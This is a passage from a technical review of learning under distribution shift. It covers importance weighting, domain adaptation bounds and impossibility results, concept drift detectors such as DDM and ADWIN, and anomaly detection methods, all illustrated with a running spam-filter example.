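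Gretton and five co-authors provide the most extensive evidence in the volume. They deliberately biased the training sample from a breast cancer dataset and varied how smooth the classifier's boundary between the classes had to be. When the boundary had to be very smooth, reweighting greatly reduced the error, almost to that of the best classifier. At the best settings, reweighting had no consistent effect and often made the results slightly worse.

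They then ran 18 comparisons on a range of datasets, choosing the model's settings by cross-validation. They tested both weights estimated by kernel mean matching and the true weights, which they knew because they had created the bias. Both kinds of weighting helped in four comparisons and both did harm in two. For telling handwritten 3s from 9s, the error fell from 15% to about 6% with the true weights and 8% with the estimated ones. For predicting survival after breast cancer surgery, it rose from 27% to 32% with the true weights and 33% with the estimated ones. Because even the true weights sometimes did harm, better estimates would not have solved the problem.

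In a 2007 paper, some of the same researchers had found that kernel mean matching always helped. They attribute the difference to the earlier paper's settings, which made the models too simple. This fits Storkey and Shimodaira's shared view about correctly specified models.

Most of these shifts were artificial. In four further tests, Gretton and co-authors trained a classifier on one laboratory's measurements of gene activity in tumours and tested it on another's. Weighting reduced the error in two cases, from 26% to 17% and from 8.6% to 5.2%. It made no difference in the third and raised the error from 3% to 9% in the fourth. They had too little data to tune the classifier by cross-validation and used a simple linear one. Gretton closes by recommending weighting mainly for such cases, where researchers choose a simpler model than they otherwise might because they have small samples or need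 an interpretable model.

There is less evidence for Sugiyama's point about model selection. When Gretton and co-authors used cross-validation to choose one setting of their breast cancer classifier, weighted and unweighted scores gave the same value. But this was only one setting on one dataset, and the spam example shows that the two scores can lead to different choices.

### Deep networks

Deep networks can often fit every training label. This makes the weights on training examples less important, because multiplying a loss of zero by 3 still gives zero. If many networks fit the training data perfectly, the weights do not determine which one training finds.

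Byrd and Lipton tested reweighting in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). In one set of experiments, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class much more weight than the other. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but this effect faded as training continued. A penalty on large parameters restored some of it, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton considered the penalty unsatisfactory because developers wouldn't know how strong to make it to produce the intended weighting.

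Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, put the blame on the usual loss function rather than on the size of the networks. Let m be the margin, a measure of how decisively the network gets an example right. For large m, the usual loss is approximately e^(−m). Since

3e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log 3)),

a weight of 3 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 3, or about 1.1. That matters when the margin is 2 but hardly at all when it is 100, and margins keep growing during training. If the loss were 1/m instead, a weight of 3 would be equivalent to dividing the margin by 3, however large it became. Wang and colleagues proved that losses of this second kind preserve the effect of weighting in linear models, and found that they could improve accuracy in neural networks too.

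Other researchers were less optimistic about keeping the usual loss. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that very large models trained with any of a broad class of weighting methods end up close to those that ordinary training produces. Penalizing the parameters did not help if the penalty was too weak to noticeably reduce accuracy on the training data.

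These results concern training, but weights can still correct a test score on held-out source data, where a network does make mistakes. Sugiyama's argument about model selection therefore applies to deep networks as well. The developer still needs good estimates of the weights, which are hard to obtain for complex inputs such as images. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem as circular, because estimating the weights requires useful features, but a network learns useful features for the target only if its training already uses the right weights. The paper's method alternates between estimating the weights and learning the features during training.

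Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2025) returned to the problem of variance in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, which studies cases where group proportions change between training and use. They retrained only the last layer of a deep network, a much smaller model than the whole. Like Kanamori and Shimodaira, they argue that the standard weights ignore variance and so are not the best choice for a limited sample. Choosing the weights together with the layer's parameters improved performance on the target distribution.

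## When can learning transfer from one distribution to another?

Importance weighting is one method of transfer learning, which uses knowledge from one distribution or task to do better on another. *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) divides transfer learning into three settings. Most of the theory concerns one of them, in which the developer has labelled source data but only unlabelled target data.

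### Three settings

Pan and Yang divide a learning problem into a domain and a task. The domain is the set of possible inputs with their distribution p(x), and the task is the set of possible outputs with the rule p(y|x). *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the first two settings with email.

| Setting | Domains | Tasks | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
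| Inductive | Same or different | Different | Some in the target | A spam filter helps to detect hoaxes in the same mailbox |
| Transductive | Different | Same | Only in the source | One user's spam filter is adapted for another user |
| Unsupervised | Different | Different | None | A large unlabelled collection helps to sort a small one into groups |

Domain adaptation and covariate shift both belong to Pan and Yang's transductive setting. Label shift doesn't fit any of their settings. It changes p(y|x), which by their definition changes the task, so it isn't transductive. A developer with labelled source emails and unlabelled target emails can't use the inductive setting, which requires some target labels, or the unsupervised setting, which assumes no labels in either domain.

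Pan and Yang found that most researchers asked what to transfer and how, and assumed that the source and target were related. Few asked when to transfer, although unrelated source data can make a model worse, a problem known as negative transfer.

Adapting a model can also reduce its accuracy when the source and target are fairly similar. Pan and Yang include results for a method that classifies product reviews as positive or negative, using unlabelled reviews to learn which words play similar roles in two product categories. Its accuracy was higher than an ordinary classifier's for 10 of 12 pairs of categories, by up to 7.4 percentage points, but lower for the other two, by 1.4 and 2.3 points.

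### A bound on target error

When does a low error on the source guarantee a low error on the target? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, answered with an inequality that much of the later theory builds on. For every classifier h in a class H, such as all linear classifiers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target.

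The divergence d compares the two input distributions by how often pairs of classifiers in H disagree on them. Each pair has one disagreement rate on source inputs and another on target inputs. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs, is ½d.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single classifier in H achieves on the two distributions.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier. Wherever h is wrong about a target input, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. The source and target errors of h* sum to λ, so combining these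 inequalities gives the bound.

The spam filter whose only input is an email's length is simple enough that we can calculate every term. The four possible filters flag all emails, none, only long ones, or only short ones. The table uses the same shifts as before.

| | No shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source error of either filter below | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
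| ½d | 0% | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| λ | 36% | 52% | 28% | 46% |
| Bound on target error | 54% | 110% | 46% | 78% |
| True target error, flagging long emails | 18% | 34% | 26% | 28% |
| True target error, flagging nothing | 18% | 34% | 10% | 50% |

The bound is correct in every column, but it is loose. Under covariate shift it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Even with no shift it is three times the true error. The bound is loose because length predicts spam poorly, so even the best filter makes many mistakes, and λ is the sum of its error rates on both distributions. The bound is much more useful when some classifier in H is nearly perfect on both.

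*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended the theory to other measures of loss. Its bound compares h with the best source classifier rather than with the true labels. With no shift, it would guarantee an error of at most 18% for the best spam filter, instead of 54%.

### The term that needs target labels

A developer can estimate ε_S(h) from labelled source data and d from unlabelled inputs. To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as in one of the methods for estimating importance weights. If the best such classifier has an error rate of e on equal numbers of each, then

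½d = 1 − 2e.

In the covariate shift example, the best classifier was right 70% of the time, so its error rate was 0.3. This gives ½d = 1 − 2(0.3) = 0.4, as in the table.

This calculation is harder for realistic classifiers. Finding the linear classifier with the lowest error is computationally intractable in general, so Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used an approximation. It gives a lower bound on d, but the theorem needs an upper bound.

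The full theorem also has a term for the error in estimating d from a limited sample. In their experiments on product reviews, they had at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per category and a linear classifier with 1,600 features. With 5,000 reviews from each of two categories, this term alone would be nearly 10, although an error rate can't exceed 1. They acknowledged that they had too little data for meaningful numbers, and instead checked whether the theory predicted the right pattern. As predicted, classifiers made more errors when the source category was further from the target by their measure.

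Developers cannot estimate λ from unlabelled data alone, because λ includes the target error of h*. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that someone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They assumed that λ was negligible for the reviews, because a classifier that could identify all the positive and negative words should work for any product. This assumption is a judgement about language, and developers have to make a similar judgement for every new problem.

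Most later bounds have the same problem. Of the 24 entries in Redko and colleagues' table of results, 16 contain a term that developers can't estimate.

### Making the features match

The bound applies to a classifier trained only on the source, so if all the bound's terms are small, that classifier will do well on the target without adaptation. In the lecture *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) therefore describes such results as answering the question "When is domain adaptation not needed?"

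When d is large, a developer can try to reduce it by changing the features that the classifier uses. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, presents an early version of the theory that was already about the choice of features. The developer looks for features that make the two distributions look alike but still allow accurate classification of the source, and can then treat both as one distribution.

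Yaroslav Ganin, Victor Lempitsky and their co-authors turned this idea into a method for training neural networks, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). It has three parts:

- A feature extractor converts each input into features.
- A label predictor learns to classify the source examples from those features.
- A discriminator learns to tell whether the features came from a source input or a target input.

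Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce its error and the feature extractor to increase that error. If even a good discriminator does no better than chance, then e is close to 50% and ½d is close to zero. The method therefore reduces the first two terms of the bound together. It does not control λ, which can grow as the features change.

### A perfect match with 100% error

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how badly this can fail with an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 for those above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 for those below 1½. The rule that assigns 1 to inputs between −½ and 1½ and 0 to all others is correct on both distributions, so λ = 0 if H includes that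 rule.

Now suppose that the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator could tell them apart. But the correct label is 1 for source features above ½ and for target features below ½. A classifier that is right about a feature in one distribution is therefore wrong about the same feature in the other. Its two error rates always add up to 100%, so the new features have raised λ from 0 to 1, and a classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

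A mapping that subtracted each target input from 2, reversing their order, would have worked. The features would match just as well, and the label would be 1 for features above ½ in both distributions. The two mappings give the same source error and the same divergence, so the training objective has the same value for the mapping that works and the one that fails.

The original problem satisfied the covariate shift assumption because one rule determined all the labels. The bad mapping turned it into concept shift, since the same feature now has different labels in the source and the target.

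Matching feature distributions also causes errors when label frequencies differ. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any spam filter that uses only those features will flag the same share of emails in both. Suppose 18% of source emails and 50% of target emails are spam. A filter that flags 18% in both must be wrong about at least 32% of the target emails. Flagging more could reduce errors on the target but would add errors on the source, and the two error rates would still add up to at least 32%.

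Zhao and colleagues proved a more general limit that also covers imperfect matches:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)².

Here d_Y measures the difference in label frequencies and d_Z the difference in features, both as Jensen–Shannon distances. The result applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. This limit is weaker than the one the simple argument gives for perfectly matched features. It is only about 4% for the spam example, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't the tightest possible.

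They also trained DANN to transfer between collections of digit images that differ in how often each digit occurs. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target rose within the first 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theory, although ordinary overfitting to the source may have contributed.

Other researchers found similar problems. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) contains an example in which feature matching does worse than random guessing, even though a classifier trained on the source alone would transfer. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that adaptation can fail even when some set of features both matches the distributions and allows the best possible predictions.

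### What no algorithm can guarantee

These failures concern one family of methods, so a better algorithm might avoid them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved limits that apply to every algorithm without target labels. They knew that a small d and a small λ together make adaptation possible, and they showed that the covariate shift assumption can't replace either condition.

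An example with many evenly spaced points on a line shows why λ has to be small. The source contains only the odd-numbered points and the target only the even-numbered ones. H contains thresholds, which assign the label 1 to everything left of some position and 0 to everything else. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of each distribution, so d is tiny.

Suppose every source label is 0, and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. As in Ben-David's example from the 2009 volume, no point occurs in both distributions, so covariate shift holds either way. The developer would have the same data in both cases. Any classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. A similar construction shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough when d is large.

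The same paper gives an example in which reweighting is either perfect or disastrous, depending on the target labels. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold classifier for the source switches from 1 to 0 at 0.7. It is wrong only on source inputs above 0.9, and it labels every target input 0. Reweighting uses only the source inputs above 0.9, which all have label 1, so the resulting classifier labels every target input 1.

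Reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to zero if covariate shift holds, but raises it from zero to 100% if the target labels are actually 0. The developer needs a target label to tell which case applies, and here one is enough.

Even when adaptation is possible in principle, it may need too much data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner considered problems with covariate shift, overlapping distributions and a very simple class of classifiers that includes a perfect one for the target. In the worst case, the number of examples required still grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. An email filter that checks whether each of 100 words is present has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so it could need around 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, emails. That is more than anyone has, even though most of them could be unlabelled emails from the target.

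These are worst cases, and transfer often works in practice. One possible reason, given in Ben-David's lecture, is that the boundaries between classes may run mainly through regions with few inputs. If so, under covariate shift and with enough overlap, one can give each target input the label of the nearest source example. The first open question listed at the end of the lecture is "Which assumptions make sense in practice?"

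### Target labels and pretrained models

A modest number of target labels makes the problem much easier. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues studied training that minimizes a mixture of the two errors,

α × target error + (1 − α) × source error.

The best α depends on how many labelled source and target examples there are, how complex the classifiers are and how far apart the distributions are. For values close to those in the product review experiments, under the theory, it is best to ignore the source data once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples. Beyond that point, any amount of source data would add more error than it removed.

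Most of this theory assumes that the developer has data from both distributions, but developers who use pretrained models often don't. *Transfer Learning*, a Cambridge University Press textbook by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, describes pretraining as transfer through the model. Someone trains a deep network on plentiful data, and others then reuse its parameters for their own tasks.

A developer who fine-tunes such a network on labelled target examples is in Pan and Yang's inductive setting. They can measure the target error on examples they hold back, so they don't need a bound. The theory assumes that a developer without target labels can estimate how far the target is from the pretraining data, but they can't do this if they can't obtain that data. If the network's features leave out something the new task depends on, λ will be large for any classifier that uses only those features.

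### Choosing a survey or textbook

Pan and Yang's survey is still useful for learning the different kinds of transfer, but it doesn't state the Ben-David bound. Its derivation of importance weights correctly starts with the target probability divided by the source probability, but mistakenly inverts the ratio in the final formula. A student who used that formula would give long emails in the spam example a weight of 1/3 instead of 3. Pan and Yang refer readers to the 2009 volume for reweighting methods.

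The survey by Redko and colleagues is the best source for the theory. It shortens their book *Advances in Domain Adaptation Theory* and leaves out the proofs. It explains the necessary learning theory first, then covers both the bounds and the impossibility results, but it is demanding for anyone who hasn't studied learning theory. Wouter Kouw and Marco Loog's *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2019) is closer in approach to the 2009 volume, since it distinguishes prior, covariate and concept shift.

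University lectures also teach this material. Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) gives a version of the bound with separate terms for the change in inputs and the change in the labelling rule, which makes its connection to covariate and concept shift easier to see. Mohri's *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms* covers the version for other losses.

*Transfer Learning*, whose four authors include Pan and Yang, has the gentlest introduction of these texts. It repeats the survey's remark that avoiding negative transfer is an important open issue. But its introduction relies heavily on the distance between domains. It suggests that transfer will be fruitful when two domains are close, and says developers can often measure this distance from the features. The concept shift in the spam example is a counterexample, because the distance between the input distributions is zero but the error of the filter that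 flags long emails rises from 18% to 26%.

The book's main analogy is an American driver who visits Britain, where people drive on the left. Yang, Zhang and colleagues advise looking for what stays the same, which is that the driver sits on the side nearest the centre of the road. This is good advice for someone who knows about both countries, but a driver who had only seen American roads would have found "keep to the right" just as reliable and could not tell from that experience which rule still holds in Britain.

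## How do texts on data streams teach change over time?

A data stream is a sequence of examples that arrive over time, such as the emails in an inbox, and a model can keep learning as they arrive. Research on data streams assumes that models get feedback that reveals changes, as an American driver in Britain would from the oncoming traffic. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) describes concept drift as the stream "counterpart of dataset shift".

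Much of the 2009 volume compares two fixed distributions, with labels for only one of them. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) instead describes a loop in which the model predicts an output, later receives the correct label, and can use the error to update itself before the next prediction. This avoids the impossibility results for domain adaptation because target labels arrive, though only after the model predicts. The problem is then how quickly one can detect a change and how much old data to discard.

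### Patterns of change

Most texts teach four patterns. The examples here come from Gama and colleagues.

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A new distribution replaces the old one at once | A chemical plant installs a sensor with a different calibration |
| Incremental | The distribution passes through intermediate stages | A sensor slowly wears out |
| Gradual | Old and new distributions alternate, and the new one becomes more common | A reader loses interest in houses and turns to holiday homes, with some relapses |
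| Recurring | An earlier distribution returns | Fashions come back |

The pattern of change affects what to do with old data. After a sudden and lasting change, the old data may be useless, but if the change is seasonal, a developer should keep the old model for next year. A single odd example is an outlier rather than drift, and the model shouldn't adapt to it.

Gradual and incremental drift can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose the share of long emails rises from 20% to 60% while the rule for spam stays the same. Halfway through an incremental change, 40% of emails are long. Halfway through a gradual change, half the emails come from the old distribution, where 20% are long, and half from the new one, where 60% are, so 40% are long overall. A filter that uses only length would receive the same mix of emails either way.

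Webb and colleagues found earlier definitions of "gradual" drift too vague and proposed measuring drift instead. Magnitude is the distance between the distributions at the start and the end. Path length is the total distance the distribution moves in between. If the share of long emails rises steadily from 20% to 60%, the magnitude and path length are both 40 percentage points. If it rises to 60%, falls back to 20% and rises to 60% again, the magnitude is still 40 points but the path length is 120. Dividing path length by duration gives the average rate of drift.

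These measures are precise, but they require knowing the distribution at every moment, which Webb and colleagues acknowledge is often infeasible with real data. They also point out that the usual patterns depend on stable periods between changes, which many streams may not have.

### Real and virtual drift

Real drift changes p(y|x), and virtual drift changes only p(x). In another of Gama and colleagues' examples, someone looking for a home reads property news. Once the reader has bought a house and wants a holiday, articles about houses stop being relevant and articles about holiday homes become relevant. This is real drift because the same article now has a different label.

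Texts on data streams use terms as inconsistently as other texts do. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven names for real drift, including "population drift", which Gama and colleagues use for something else. Their survey first defines virtual drift as a change in p(x) that does not affect p(y|x), and a few lines later as any change in p(x).

Texts also disagree about whether virtual drift makes models worse. According to *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022), it doesn't, but developers must still detect it because it can cause false alarms. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) says that virtual drift can reduce accuracy too. The spam example supports the second view, since covariate shift nearly doubled the error of both crude filters.

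In one experiment, Webb and colleagues generated data streams with five inputs, each with three possible values, and assigned one correct class to each of the 243 combinations. After 100,000 examples, they changed how often each combination occurred but not its class. Error rates jumped, and larger changes caused larger jumps, even though a model that had learned the class of all 243 combinations would have made no errors before or after the change.

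Decision trees, which classify by applying a series of tests to the inputs, had not learned some of the rare combinations. The change made some of these common, which also gave the trees a chance to learn them. Webb and colleagues followed one kind of tree for another million examples on pairs of streams, one with a large change and one without. By the end, the error was lower with the change in 126 pairs, lower without it in 75, and tied in the rest.

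After real drift, old examples may have the wrong labels, so methods often discard the model and train a new one. *A Systematic Study* warns against doing this after virtual drift, when the old labels are still correct.

### The Drift Detection Method

Both the survey and the main textbook on data streams teach the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues published in 2004 in *Learning with Drift Detection*. DDM tracks a model's error rate as it learns. The error rate should fall or stay level if the distribution doesn't change, so a significant rise suggests drift.

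After i examples, let p be the share the model has got wrong. The standard deviation of this estimate is

s = √(p(1 − p)/i).

DDM remembers the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest, and calls them p_min and s_min. After each new example it checks two limits:

- **Warning:** p + s ≥ p_min + 2s_min. DDM starts storing examples.
- **Drift:** p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min. DDM discards the old model and trains a new one on the examples stored since the warning.

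If the error falls again before reaching the drift limit, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose the minimum comes at example 1,000, with an error rate of 10%. Then s_min is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or about 0.0095, so the warning limit is about 0.119 and the drift limit about 0.128. If the model then starts getting exactly 30% of examples wrong, p + s passes the warning limit after about 50 more examples and the drift limit after about 105, so the new model starts with only about 55 training examples.

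The original paper links the two limits to confidence levels of 95% and 99%. But DDM repeats the comparison after every example, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a long stream can be well above 1%.

DDM also can't distinguish real drift from virtual drift. Under the covariate shift in the spam example, it would detect a rise in either filter's error and discard training data that were still correct. Under the concept shift, the filter that flags long emails makes more errors, which DDM would eventually detect, but the filter that flags nothing makes fewer, so DDM would signal no drift even though the rule had changed. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer's *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the general connection between a model's loss and real drift "rather vague".

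Gama, Medas and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets with three kinds of model. In one dataset, the change reversed every label. A neural network trained on all the data had an error of 48.9%, close to guessing, because half of its training data contradicted the other half. With DDM the error was 1.9%. The benefit was much smaller when the model was too simple for the task. A perceptron, which can draw only a straight line, had an error of about 41% with or without DDM on a dataset where a series of circles separated the classes.

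### ADWIN

DDM averages the error over all examples since its last reset, so it is slow to detect change after a long stable period. Another option is to average over a window of recent examples, where a shorter window reacts faster but gives noisier estimates. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà designed ADWIN ("adaptive windowing") to choose the window's length automatically.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent numbers between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each error and 0 for each correct prediction. As new numbers arrive, it does the following:

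1. It adds the new number to the window.
2. It considers ways of cutting the window into an older part with n₀ numbers and a newer part with n₁.
3. It compares the averages of the two parts. If they differ by more than a limit ε, it drops the older part and reports a change.
4. It repeats this until no cut gives a large enough difference.

With n numbers in the whole window, the limit is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

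A smaller δ means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Because m is small when either part is small, a few unusual examples are not enough to trigger a cut. (Gama and colleagues' survey prints m as twice this value, which would make the limit about 30% too low.)

If the same model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 examples and 30% after that, and δ is 0.2, the survey's suggested default, then the limit is about 0.23 after 100 examples at the higher rate. The averages differ by only 0.20, so ADWIN keeps the whole window. After about 145 examples at the higher rate, the limit falls below 0.20 and ADWIN drops the first 1,000 examples.

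DDM was faster in this case, but not if the stable period had been longer:

| Examples before the error rate rises from 10% to 30% | Further examples DDM needs | Further examples ADWIN needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 105 | about 145 |
| 10,000 | about 310 | about 155 |

ADWIN also detects decreases in the error rate, so it could detect when the filter that flags nothing improves. It can also monitor inputs instead of errors. Given a 1 for each long email and a 0 for each short one, it could detect the covariate shift without labels. It stores summaries rather than every number, so its memory grows only with the logarithm of the window's length.

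### The surveys and the textbook

Gama and colleagues' survey is the standard overview, with 2,687 citations in Scopus according to its record at Eindhoven University of Technology. It divides an adaptive system into four parts, which store data, detect change, update the model and estimate its loss. This division makes it clear that a detector such as ADWIN can work with many kinds of model. The survey concentrates on real drift and leaves out methods that use only the inputs.

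*Machine Learning for Data Streams with Practical Examples in MOA* (Bifet, Gavaldà and colleagues, 2018) would suit a beginner better. The book is free online and comes with lecture slides from courses at two universities. Its chapter on change opens with spammers who adapt to a filter, then covers DDM and ADWIN, and ends with exercises. Readers can try the methods in MOA, the authors' free software. The opening part is for people without a strong programming background, and the more detailed chapters are for students and developers.

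Webb and colleagues' paper is useful for designing experiments, but it doesn't teach detection. Lu and colleagues' *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) distinguishes between detecting when drift happens, how severe it is and which inputs it affects. They found that detectors generally identify when drift happens, but few identify its severity or the inputs affected. This gap matters in practice because someone who knew that only the long emails had changed could keep what the filter had learned about short ones.

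Newer surveys are more specialized. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer cover monitoring without labels, while *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reviews and tests detectors that rely on a model's performance. The 2026 survey still teaches the four patterns, with the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of sudden drift.

### Late and missing labels

DDM can't count an error until someone supplies the correct label. For a shop that predicts tomorrow's food sales, that takes a day. In credit scoring, as Gama and colleagues point out, it may take a year to find out whether a borrower went bankrupt. A bank using DDM would then notice a change in borrowers' behaviour at least a year late, and companies that monitor deployed models can face the same delay. For an industrial boiler in the survey, engineers never had the true fuel inflow rate and could only estimate it afterwards from the recorded data.

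The survey describes the need for correct labels as a dilemma, because if they were easy to get, nobody would need the predictions. One compromise is to get a few labels, for instance by asking users whether certain emails are spam.

Without labels, a detector can compare only the inputs, so Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer say that only virtual drift needs considering in unsupervised settings. That is reasonable for monitoring the inputs themselves. But a developer who wants to know whether a classifier still works also needs to know about real drift, which can leave the inputs unchanged, as the concept shift in the spam example did.

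### What the test streams measure

Researchers need to know when the drift happened to measure a detector's false alarms and delays. They usually know this only for artificial streams, where they created the drift themselves. Many of these changes are unrealistically clean, like the reversal of every label in the DDM tests.

For real data, the DDM paper used 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia. It was unknown whether or when drift occurred in these records, so the paper measured prediction error instead. On the last day of data, a decision tree had an error of 10.4% with DDM and 18.7% when trained on all earlier data. But one day contains only 48 records, so these rates amount to five mistakes and nine. On the last week, the errors were 19.9% and 23.5%, or about 67 mistakes and 79.

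Another problem with the electricity labels is that neighbouring ones tend to be the same. Each label records how the price compares with its average over the previous 24 hours, and a price above this average is likely to still be above it half an hour later. If the label changed once every ten records on average, a classifier that always repeated the previous label would be right 90% of the time without using any inputs. Bifet and colleagues' textbook includes this "no-change" classifier as a baseline, and Gama and colleagues recommend a similar comparison with a forecast that tomorrow will be like today.

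Dependence of this kind can also make a detector look better when it raises false alarms. Each alarm makes the model forget older examples and learn from the latest ones, which tend to have the same label as the next example, so accuracy can rise even when there was no drift. Bifet addressed this problem in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*, and researchers were still working on it in 2026. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) reviews how to evaluate detectors, while *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) each propose a framework for testing them.

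Better test streams may not be enough. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza et al., 2020) notes that nobody observes the underlying distribution, only samples from it in a window. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) goes further and argues that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. For example, if people send more long emails on weekdays, comparing Sunday with Monday will show drift every week, but comparing one whole week with the next may show none.

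## How do surveys teach a model to recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Drift detectors look for changes across many examples. To recognise a single unfamiliar input, a developer needs a description of normal inputs and a way to measure how far the new one differs from them. Researchers in anomaly detection worked on this long before the term "OOD detection" existed.

In their 2009 survey *Anomaly Detection*, Varun Chandola, Arindam Banerjee and Vipin Kumar sorted anomalies into three types that later reviews still use. A point anomaly is unusual by itself, such as a damaged product. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its setting. For example, an average daily temperature below freezing would be unusual in the Amazon but not in Antarctica. A collective anomaly is a group of examples that are unusual together, such as a series of related attacks on a network.

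Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, also distinguish sensory from semantic anomalies. A cut in a carpet is a sensory anomaly because it changes the fine detail of the image. A dog among cats is a semantic anomaly. Detecting it requires features that capture the kind of animal, because a white cat can resemble a white dog, pixel by pixel, more than it resembles other cats.

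### Density, boundaries and reconstruction

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an input x for which p(x), the density of normal data, is at or below some threshold. They group most detection methods into three families.

Density methods estimate p(x). The simplest fits a Gaussian distribution to the training data. Kernel density estimation places a small bump at each training example and adds up the bumps, so it can fit more complicated distributions. But the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of features.

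One-class methods only draw a boundary around the normal data. Ruff and colleagues justify this with the principle of Vapnik's that Sugiyama and colleagues cited for density ratios, since estimating the density everywhere is harder than finding one boundary. Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for a small sphere with centre c and radius R that contains most of the n training examples. It minimizes

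R² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, ‖xᵢ − c‖² − R²),

where the second term penalizes examples outside the sphere. Reducing R² by a small amount δ saves δ but costs δ/(νn) for every example outside, so shrinking the sphere pays only while fewer than νn examples are outside. The developer can therefore use ν to set the approximate rate of false alarms. With ν = 0.05 and 1,000 training examples, about 50 end up outside.

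Reconstruction methods learn from normal data how to compress an input and then restore it. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the original and the restored version. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses by keeping only the directions in which the data vary most, while an autoencoder uses neural networks.

For example, if all the normal points lie on the line y = x, one number is enough to describe each of them. A model that reconstructs points from that number would turn (3, 1) into (2, 2), with an error of 1² + 1² = 2. But it would reconstruct (100, 100) exactly, even if every training point lay between 0 and 5, whereas a density method would flag that point.

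The review's unifying idea is to separate a method's model from the features it works on. It also classifies methods by their loss function, their regularization (restrictions that stop a trivial solution) and whether they use Bayesian inference. The main distinction gives a grid:

| | Raw inputs | Kernel features | Features learned by a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Gaussian | Kernel density estimation | Generative adversarial network |
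| One-class | Smallest ellipsoid | SVDD | Deep one-class classification |
| Reconstruction | PCA | Kernel PCA | Autoencoder |

A student can see from the grid that SVDD and its deep version both fit a sphere around the data, but in different feature spaces, so an improvement to one may work for the other. For instance, researchers have extended both to use several spheres. The grid also helps explain why the deep version needs an extra safeguard. A network that learns its own features could minimise the training loss by mapping every input to the centre of the sphere, which would leave it unable to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

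Ruff and colleagues tested all nine methods on corrupted handwritten digits and on photographs of faulty products and materials. They measured the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal input. For toothbrushes, PCA and kernel PCA scored highest, at 98.3%, while the autoencoder scored 49.4%, no better than chance. For screws, the generative adversarial network scored 99.6% and SVDD 8.6%, so SVDD usually ranked a faulty screw as more normal than a good one.

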